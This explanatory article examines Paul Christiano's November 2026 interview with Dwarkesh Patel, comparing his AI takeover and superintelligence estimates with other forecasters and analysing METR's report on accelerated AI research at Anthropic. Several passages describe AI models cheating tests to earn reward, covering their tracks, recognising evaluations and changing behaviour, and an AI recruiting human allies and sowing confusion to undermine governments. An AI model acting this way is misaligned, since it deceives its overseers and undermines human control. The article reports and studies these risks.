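# Paul Christiano's November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on AI takeover

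## What is the interview, and who is Paul Christiano?

On 16 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist who has worked for more than a decade on keeping advanced AI under human control. Christiano said that if AI companies carry on as they are, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human institutions against people's wishes. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano gave his own definition in a lecture a week before the interview. He said that in a takeover, AI systems control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wants to stop them has about as much chance as a lone person trying to stop the US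 military.

People have long warned of AI takeover, but Christiano's warning drew attention because of the date he put on it and because of who he is. He helped invent the training method that made chatbots usable, and he now sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, one of the companies he was warning about. Constantin put the board seat in the headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's record gave his words considerable weight, while Wilkins, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026), thought the seat undercut the warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, this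 is very nearly the world Christiano might have described in 2016.

Christiano appeared as a private citizen and, Constantin reports, stressed that he was not passing on the board's views. His forecasts and his call for a pause are not OpenAI's position.

### The episode

The interview lasts 99 minutes. On the episode page, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), it has nine chapters, which run in this order:

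| Start | Approximate length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | 12 min | How close AIs are to being able to overthrow a government |
| 0:11:44 | 9 min | Why an AI might want to take over |
| 0:20:49 | 15 min | How a takeover could happen |
| 0:35:35 | 18 min | Weak security at AI companies, and theft by China |
| 0:53:15 | 6 min | Why to pause now and not later |
| 0:59:31 | 12 min | Whether superintelligence would learn well from real-world experience |
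| 1:11:32 | 11 min | The loss of performance when a system trained in simulation meets the real world |
| 1:22:23 | 6 min | Why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has sped up |
| 1:27:57 | 11 min | The plan for keeping superintelligence under control |

The longest single chapter is about theft. The topic that gets the most time, with two chapters and 23 minutes, is whether an AI trained inside a data center could cope outside it. Patel has discussed this question before. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a video from eight days later, he says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, so he questions Christiano as someone who doubts the speed of the change but largely accepts that it is coming.

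### The terms of the argument

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Anyone who copies them has the model and can run it without paying to train it again.

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely, regardless of why it scored well. If a coding model can pass a test either by fixing the bug or by cheating, the procedure reinforces both behaviors.

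Alignment is the work of making an AI do what people ask, in the way they mean it, which is separate from making the AI capable. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*.

Companies can build a stronger model by using more computing power, or by finding better training methods that get a stronger model from the same computing power. Researchers call the second approach algorithmic progress, and Christiano wants companies to pause it in particular. Because training methods are ideas, they normally spread through the industry, and they are far easier to steal than a building full of chips.

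An intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do the next round of research faster. Its feared end point is superintelligence, which writers define differently. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Christiano requires only "almost everything", and adds that humans would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. His definition is a little less demanding and fits his subject better, since an AI could overpower people while remaining worse than they are at a few things.

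### From OpenAI to government and back

Christiano has a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the U.S. Department of Commerce press release that announced his government post in 2024. From 2017 to 2021, he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he was a main developer of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

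In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. A second model learns from those ratings to predict which answers people will like. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

Patel writes on the episode page that Christiano invented RLHF, but says in his spoken introduction that Christiano "helped invent" it. The spoken version is safer, because the Department of Commerce credits Christiano with pioneering work on the method and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational contributions to it. Hinton told reporters in October that RLHF made the public release of today's chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, as Scott reported in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). But Hinton and Christiano both now regard it as a stopgap. Hinton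 said in Toronto that a system can learn to produce answers that people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. He leads its research on what happens inside neural networks, as opposed to their outward behavior. He also launched a project to have outsiders test the most advanced models. That project is now at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In the interview, Christiano cites METR's measurements as evidence that progress has sped up, though he helped start the organization's work.

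Christiano's next job was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Patel gives this title on the episode page, but in the spoken introduction he calls Christiano head of the institute itself. According to the official announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on a leadership team whose director was Elizabeth Kelly. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, gives the date as 16 April 2024 in its notice of the same title. Christiano's task was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, above all for abilities that bear on national security.

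The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still listed him as a senior technical adviser there. That month he also joined the Foundation's board. According to the Foundation's notice, he is a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both. His influence comes mainly through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter and oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. In his government role he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

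### The September statement

Christiano had already published much of what he told Patel. He called the risk of losing control of AI "now acute" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September 2026. He wrote that a rapid acceleration in what AI can do might lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

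The first of his two reasons was speed. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate was several months to several years. Once AIs do the research, each improvement in algorithms provides more and better researchers to work on the next one. He thought this feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

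His other reason was the way companies train AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers had long thought that such an agent could, in theory, come to undermine human control, gather power and cover its tracks in pursuit of goals that are merely correlated with reward. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and the consequences of failure worse. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and he wrote that most people could die if that happens.

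Christiano's career makes him a well-informed judge of how these systems work, but his statement is tentative. He called the existing evidence on the research loop "very uncertain". In a footnote he put the overall risk at 4% over the next year, and added that his numbers expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a model that yields precise or stable estimates.

He wrote that he joined OpenAI because it could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He did not mean his arrival as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices, and he asked the rest of the world to judge every developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. He thought developers could do a good deal alone by slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about risk, and working toward shared safety standards, but that getting the risk to an acceptable level would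 still take coordination within and between countries.

In September, Christiano wrote of slowing down only "as necessary" and did not mention stolen models or methods. Ten weeks later, he told Patel that companies should stop improving their training algorithms right away because their security is too weak to prevent the results from being stolen.

### The Hinton Lectures

He had presented much of this to a live audience the week before, when he gave all three of the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto on consecutive evenings. The lectures are an annual series on AI safety, hosted by Hinton and run by the AI Safety Foundation, which Hinton co-founded. The foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* gives the dates as Monday 9, Tuesday 10 and Wednesday 11 November, but Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, says the first was on the Tuesday.

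Monday's discussion covered what recent AI behavior reveals about the alignment problem and what researchers are doing about it. On Tuesday, Christiano turned to AI that speeds up its own development. He pointed to October's surge of AI results in mathematics and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning, according to Scott (2026) in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He also described how an AI resisting a government might recruit human allies and spread confusion about who was to blame, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). On Wednesday, he discussed governance and warned that AI systems can recognize a test and change their behavior to suit it, which makes good results hard to trust.

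During the lectures, he also said that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the means to slow down later. He said that in practice this meant "not training GPT-7" while safeguards catch up.

The interview therefore overlaps a good deal with the lectures, but it covers two subjects at greater length. The first is the theft of AI technology. Gibbs reports that in Toronto, Christiano described the danger that the United States might decide development had become unsafe only after an adversary already had the key technology. With Patel, he spent almost 18 minutes on the security of AI companies and, on that basis, called for a halt to work on better training algorithms. The second is whether an AI trained entirely inside a data center could act effectively in the outside world. Patel pressed him on this question for longer than on anything else, and the organizers'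 descriptions of the three lectures do not mention it.

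## How likely does Christiano think an AI takeover is within a year?

Christiano gave Patel a rough estimate, saying that a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that slowed them down much. His first estimate must therefore include some chance that they take such precautions.

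Christiano separately estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in the same year, assuming nobody slows down. Superintelligence could arrive without a takeover if people kept control of it.

Christiano had also estimated the risk of takeover within three years. Wells quotes him in Toronto calling it "high" and, on the fastest path, "something like a coin flip". *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in September he put it at 15%, alongside his 4% for one year.

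| Occasion | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of human control | 1 year | None (all things considered) | 4% |
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of human control | 3 years | None (all things considered) | 15% |
| Toronto lecture | AI takeover | 6–12 months | None stated | "Meaningful risk" |
| Toronto lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | None stated | "High risk" |
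| Toronto lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
| Interview | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Interview | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, few precautions | Significantly above 10% |
| Interview | Superintelligence | 1 year | Current trajectory, no slowing | Perhaps 1 in 3 |

None of these estimates is the chance that everyone dies. In the lecture Wells quotes, Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. He thought even a takeover that killed nobody would end human self-determination.

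He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but he didn't attach a probability or a date to that claim. An AI accident could be the most likely cause of death with a probability well below 50%, as long as heart disease, cancer and every other single cause were each less likely.

### How others reported the figures

Patel's headline for the episode says we could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government. It leaves open whether they would do so. Christiano's own wording, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, was more tentative. He thought that such AI being three, six or 12 months away was plausible enough to make finding out the top priority.

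In his written summary, Patel says the one-in-three chance is for "superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government". Christiano gave it for superintelligence, without that qualification. The two are close in meaning, given how Christiano defines superintelligence. But an AI might be able to overthrow a government while still being worse than people at many things, so the chance of AI with that ability should be at least one in three.

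Other writers drop the conditions or the dates. Constantin quotes Christiano accurately, but the headline turns his comparison into "about 10%". Mowshowitz opens with a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and leaves out the three-year period. Wilkins shortens that period to "the next year or so", and says Christiano warned that AI accidents will within months become the most likely cause of death.

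Wilkins also wrongly quotes Christiano as giving a 20% chance that within a year people will be unable to live normally because they are "dead or enslaved", or because of collateral damage. Wilkins cites Dellinger for the lecture, but Dellinger attributes the words to a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Shlegeris was also describing a broader event than a takeover, since his 20% includes disruption from released bioweapons or major wars.

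### Why the figures cannot simply be multiplied

The estimates could be combined by multiplying the chance of superintelligence by the chance that a takeover follows it. If, purely as an illustration, superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and a takeover followed half the time, the risk of takeover would be 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. If the total risk were instead 10% and the chance of superintelligence were still one in three, the chance of a takeover following superintelligence would be 10% ÷ 1/3, or 30%.

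Christiano said that in a rapid intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, people would "quite likely" become unable to control the systems at some point. He did not give a number for the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists, and neither the 50% nor the 30% is an estimate of it.

The two sums disagree because the one in three applies only if nobody slows down, while the 10% includes the possibility that somebody does. Suppose there is an even chance that developers slow down, and that the risk of takeover is 17% if they don't and 3% if they do. The average is 10%, which is compatible with a takeover following superintelligence half the time, provided that slowing down works.

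The coin-flip estimate can't be the missing factor either, because it is already an estimate of takeover, and multiplying it by the chance of superintelligence would count the same uncertainty twice. It also covers three years. Spread evenly, a 50% risk over that period is about 21% a year, and Christiano said that much of the risk comes later, which would make the first year's share smaller. That fits reasonably well with "significantly more than" 10% for a year at full speed.

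A proper calculation would fix one policy and one period, and then add two routes to takeover:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover if superintelligence arrives) + P(no superintelligence) × P(takeover without it)

The second term matters if a less capable system could seize power. Timing matters too, because a superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month might not take over until after the year ended. Christiano's estimates are consistent with one another when their conditions are included, but he gives too few numbers to fill in the formula.

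### How far he has moved

Christiano's wording does not establish that his one-year estimate rose from 4% in his September statement to about 10% in the interview ten weeks later. In proportional terms, 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1%, since it is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He did say that the danger had been on his mind especially over the past few weeks, and he cited new evidence of fast progress. He may well have become more worried, but the two figures alone cannot show by how much.

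The change since 2023 is clearer, but Christiano's numbers from that year are easy to misread. Patel introduced the 2023 interview by saying that Christiano had "relatively modest timelines" of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, without saying what the percentages referred to. Patel had asked about AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would capture much of a star's energy, not about takeover or superintelligence. Christiano took that capability to mean having around a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth.

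Christiano said in the interview that the figures were already six to nine months old and "pretty made up". When he tried to rebuild the 2040 estimate from its parts, he got about 60% instead of 40%, and said he had no idea which he would endorse on reflection.

Christiano's reasoning in 2023 allows a rough comparison with today. He thought a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably require AI that could do human jobs by 2026 or 2027. He gave the sphere a 15% chance, which implied at least about a 15% chance of that kind of AI by then.

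He also estimated this more directly by considering a model two generations beyond GPT-4. He gave it about even odds of being smart enough to match people in the relevant ways, and about even odds of fitting into jobs without much extra work. Together, these give 25%, before allowing for delays.

In 2023, Christiano gave something like a 15% to 25% chance of AI that could replace human workers by about now. In November 2026, he gave about a 33% chance of superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by late 2027. This is a large change, but he had never ruled out an early date. He explained in 2023 that his forecast was spread fairly evenly over the coming years because nobody had a good trend to extrapolate from. AI systems were improving quickly, but there was little proof that they could do very useful intellectual work.

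His view of the danger has changed less. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline, and at roughly 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. In Toronto he described the same odds, a coin flip, under a similar condition, but now within three years. This supports Mowshowitz's remark that Christiano's picture is an old one apart from the timing.

### What kind of evidence a personal probability is

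There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate the risk, so Christiano's percentages are subjective beliefs, as he said of his September figures. Häggström notes that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is. The same person can arrive at either 40% or 60% for the same event on the same day, so the gap between 4% and 10% should not carry much weight either. A forecast this rough can still distinguish a 10% risk from a risk of one in a thousand.

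Waiting a year will not test the estimates very well. Someone who put the risk of a takeover at 10% already expected a 90% chance of reaching November 2027 without one. The forecast of superintelligence is a little easier to test. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to Christiano's one in three and a skeptic's 5%. If AI development then continues at full speed for a year without producing superintelligence, the weight on Christiano's view should fall only from 50% to about 41%. If companies do slow down, the condition on his forecast isn't met, and the observer learns even less.

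Dellinger raises a different doubt, saying that some of the researchers giving warnings work for nonprofits that need to raise money, and that a sense of urgency helps them do it. But Dellinger grants that they have considerable expertise and know which warning signs to look for. Whether a particular estimate is right depends on the reasons behind it, so neither point settles the question. Forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence still disagree.

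### Other forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, both gave forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation Patel released eleven days after the Christiano interview. Patel set out his own view three days before that interview, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave his view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, which dates from August 2026 or earlier, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

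| Forecaster | When AIs can do AI research as well as the best people, or automate it fully | When AIs match or beat human experts at almost everything |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Several months to several years | Perhaps 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows |
| Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
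| Greenblatt | Median around 2030 or 2031 | Median around 2033 |
| Erdil | No separate figure | 10–20% within three years |

The entries describe slightly different events, and some are medians while others are probabilities. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster could give superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and still have a median several years away, so Greenblatt's dates are closer to Christiano's estimate than they look. Greenblatt also expects AI to overtake people at every job within about a year of fully automating AI research, although his medians for the two events are further apart.

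Kokotajlo is the most pessimistic of the five about takeover itself. He thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, whereas Christiano gives even odds over three years on the fastest path. Kokotajlo said this while correcting Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, but Dellinger quotes no probability from him.

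These views are not independent, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than they would be from people who don't talk to each other. Greenblatt and Shlegeris work at the same organization, as do Kokotajlo and Lifland. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over three months of debating the question on and off his podcast.

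Erdil is the clearest dissenter. His 10–20% over three years averages between 3% and 7% a year, compared with Christiano's 33% for the coming year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that society needs a workable plan on either estimate.

Erdil traces his disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly to the question of how far AI can improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He accepts that the feedback loop Christiano described in September could happen, but does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that it will.

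## Why does he think superintelligence could arrive so soon?

Christiano's main worry for the very short term is that AI systems are taking over the work of developing AI. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that this automation brings "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor" in AI research. Superintelligence within a year is easier to believe if every new model speeds up work on the next one than if human researchers have to do all the work at their usual pace.

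### The feedback loop

The loop starts with a model that is good enough to do some research. It writes code, runs experiments and monitors training runs, and some of the experiments lead to better training methods. The company uses those methods to train a better model on the same chips, then uses the new model for research, which it does better than the old one. If the new methods also reduce the compute needed to run the model, the company can run more copies at once.

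Human research has no such loop, because discovering a better training method doesn't by itself give a company more human researchers or make the ones it has smarter.

As long as people do some essential part of the work, they limit how fast all of it can go. If AIs did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. This is why forecasters focus so much on the date when AIs can do all of the work.

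### How strong the loop has to be

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. The standard simple model expresses this as one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Software quality has doubled when a company can get the same results from half the computing power.

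Suppose that AIs do all the research and that computing power doesn't hold them back. To double software quality, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, because the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last one, is therefore:

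2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice the size finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice the size takes twice as long. The table shows five doublings, assuming the first takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
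|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | About 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. With r at 2, the formula would fit an infinite number of doublings into just over 20 months, which can't happen. Researchers would eventually run out of improvements, so r has to fall, but the model can't predict when.

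It is hard to estimate r from past progress. AI companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and gathered more data at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from research alone. Erdil and Christiano can therefore disagree about r.

### Experiments need chips

The model above leaves out an important constraint, the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing an idea about training usually means training an AI system. A company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would have many ideas it couldn't test.

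Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt that allows for this. The pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where computing power is what researchers use for experiments. If labor doubles and computing power stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

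With that factor in the simple model and r at 2, each doubling still takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but research now goes only 1.46 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, and five of them take 28 months instead of 17. Progress would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if r were above about 1.8.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because more efficient training methods also reduce the computing power that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. AI companies are also still buying chips. But the scarcity of computing power is a serious objection to a very fast intelligence explosion, and the evidence Christiano cited only partly addresses it.

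### The mathematical results

Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. He adds that it can't do his video editor's job.

The results show that AI systems can do original research that experts had failed to do, at least in one field. They also show that a field can suddenly go from occasional AI contributions to hundreds in a month once the systems are good enough. This is why Christiano asked his Toronto audience to imagine the same surge in machine learning.

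Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, though. A system can check a proof by reasoning alone, often with a program that verifies every step, so it can try many approaches quickly and discard the failures. Someone with a new idea for training models often has to wait for an experiment on expensive chips, and small experiments don't always predict what happens in large ones. Proving a theorem also does little to improve the next model. So the mathematical results are good evidence that AIs can do difficult research, but weak evidence about r.

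### METR's report on Anthropic

Christiano's other evidence was a finding by METR about the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR published it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, 11 days before the interview.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

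The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
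| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

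METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

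The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the feedback loop.) Mowshowitz says outsiders could have missed the change because the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation.

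Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

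Bot Mutiny mentions two other limits on the inquiry. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

An Associated Press story, which ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. That claim goes further than METR's measurement, which covered only scores on well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between those scores and broader abilities uncertain. Models also already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

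Even so, Anthropic seems to expect to reach this pace. Before selling shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, meaning progress at twice the fastest rate previously sustained, plausibly because of AI. METR thinks Anthropic may already have reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

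### How a doubling could lead to superintelligence

Twice the old pace is still far from an intelligence explosion. Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the fullest argument connecting the two in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's argument starts from the fact that better models come from both more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Algorithmic progress would have tripled while overall progress doubled. Her own range is two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

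Algorithmic progress, in turn, depends on both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labor. To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast without more experiments, labor would have to become four to nine times as productive.

She then accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, which means the help from AI must keep growing over several months just to hold the new pace. She arrives at a factor of about ten, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported their own speed-up as about 12 times.

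The danger is that a tenfold speed-up in research labor could compound, by producing better models sooner, which then speed up the labor further. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Christiano's one-in-three chance covers the same period, so he sees that extrapolation as a real possibility but thinks it will more likely than not fail.

Cotra calls her factor of ten very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the starting estimate. If overall progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of 2, the same steps give a factor of 1.8 for algorithms and only about 3 for labor. The staff reports offer some support for the higher figure, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and doing ten times as much work doesn't necessarily teach a researcher ten times as much.

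### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A rival explanation is that Anthropic has caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes that now includes comments on METR's report. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's didn't change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's jump to AIs doing research, because the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

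Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It notes that developers made several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that test, a model gets only five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't concentrated on those conditions. So a new training method can speed up progress on many benchmarks at once without speeding up progress in every ability.

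If nostalgebraist is right, the faster pace should hold steady for a while, as OpenAI's did, whereas it should keep rising if the feedback loop is responsible. One year of noisy data is not enough to show which is happening, and the evidence that led METR to attribute the faster pace to AI is mostly secret.

Tadepalli accepts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive, but he puts its share of the acceleration below half, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more computing power to test those ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labor alone makes software progress about 2.1 times faster, while quadrupling both labor and chips makes it four times faster. If additional chips caused much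 of the acceleration at Anthropic, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks, because better software can't manufacture more chips.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AIs will do all AI research from whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. METR's report moved him strongly toward an early date for full automation, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realized. It moved him only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion.

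His reasons follow the links in the loop. A moderate improvement in models recently produced a large increase in research labor, so that link is much stronger than he had thought. A shortage of chips would weaken the next link, from labor to total research effort. The pace of progress has roughly doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the most extreme claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case a company would need more chips to discover or benefit from them. Some of the recent speed-up may have come from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning. That would mean research effort produces more progress than he expected.

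Davidson's distinction fits Christiano's September statement, in which he gave a range of dates for full automation but was more tentative about the strength of the loop. METR's report is good support for his view on automation, but he is relying on a more uncertain judgment about an explosion.

### Measurements published after the interview

OpenAI and METR both published new measurements in the week after the interview came out, so Christiano's estimates don't rest on them.

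OpenAI's report of 18 November follows its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In the September report, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It also warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as the amount of code written or number of experiments run.

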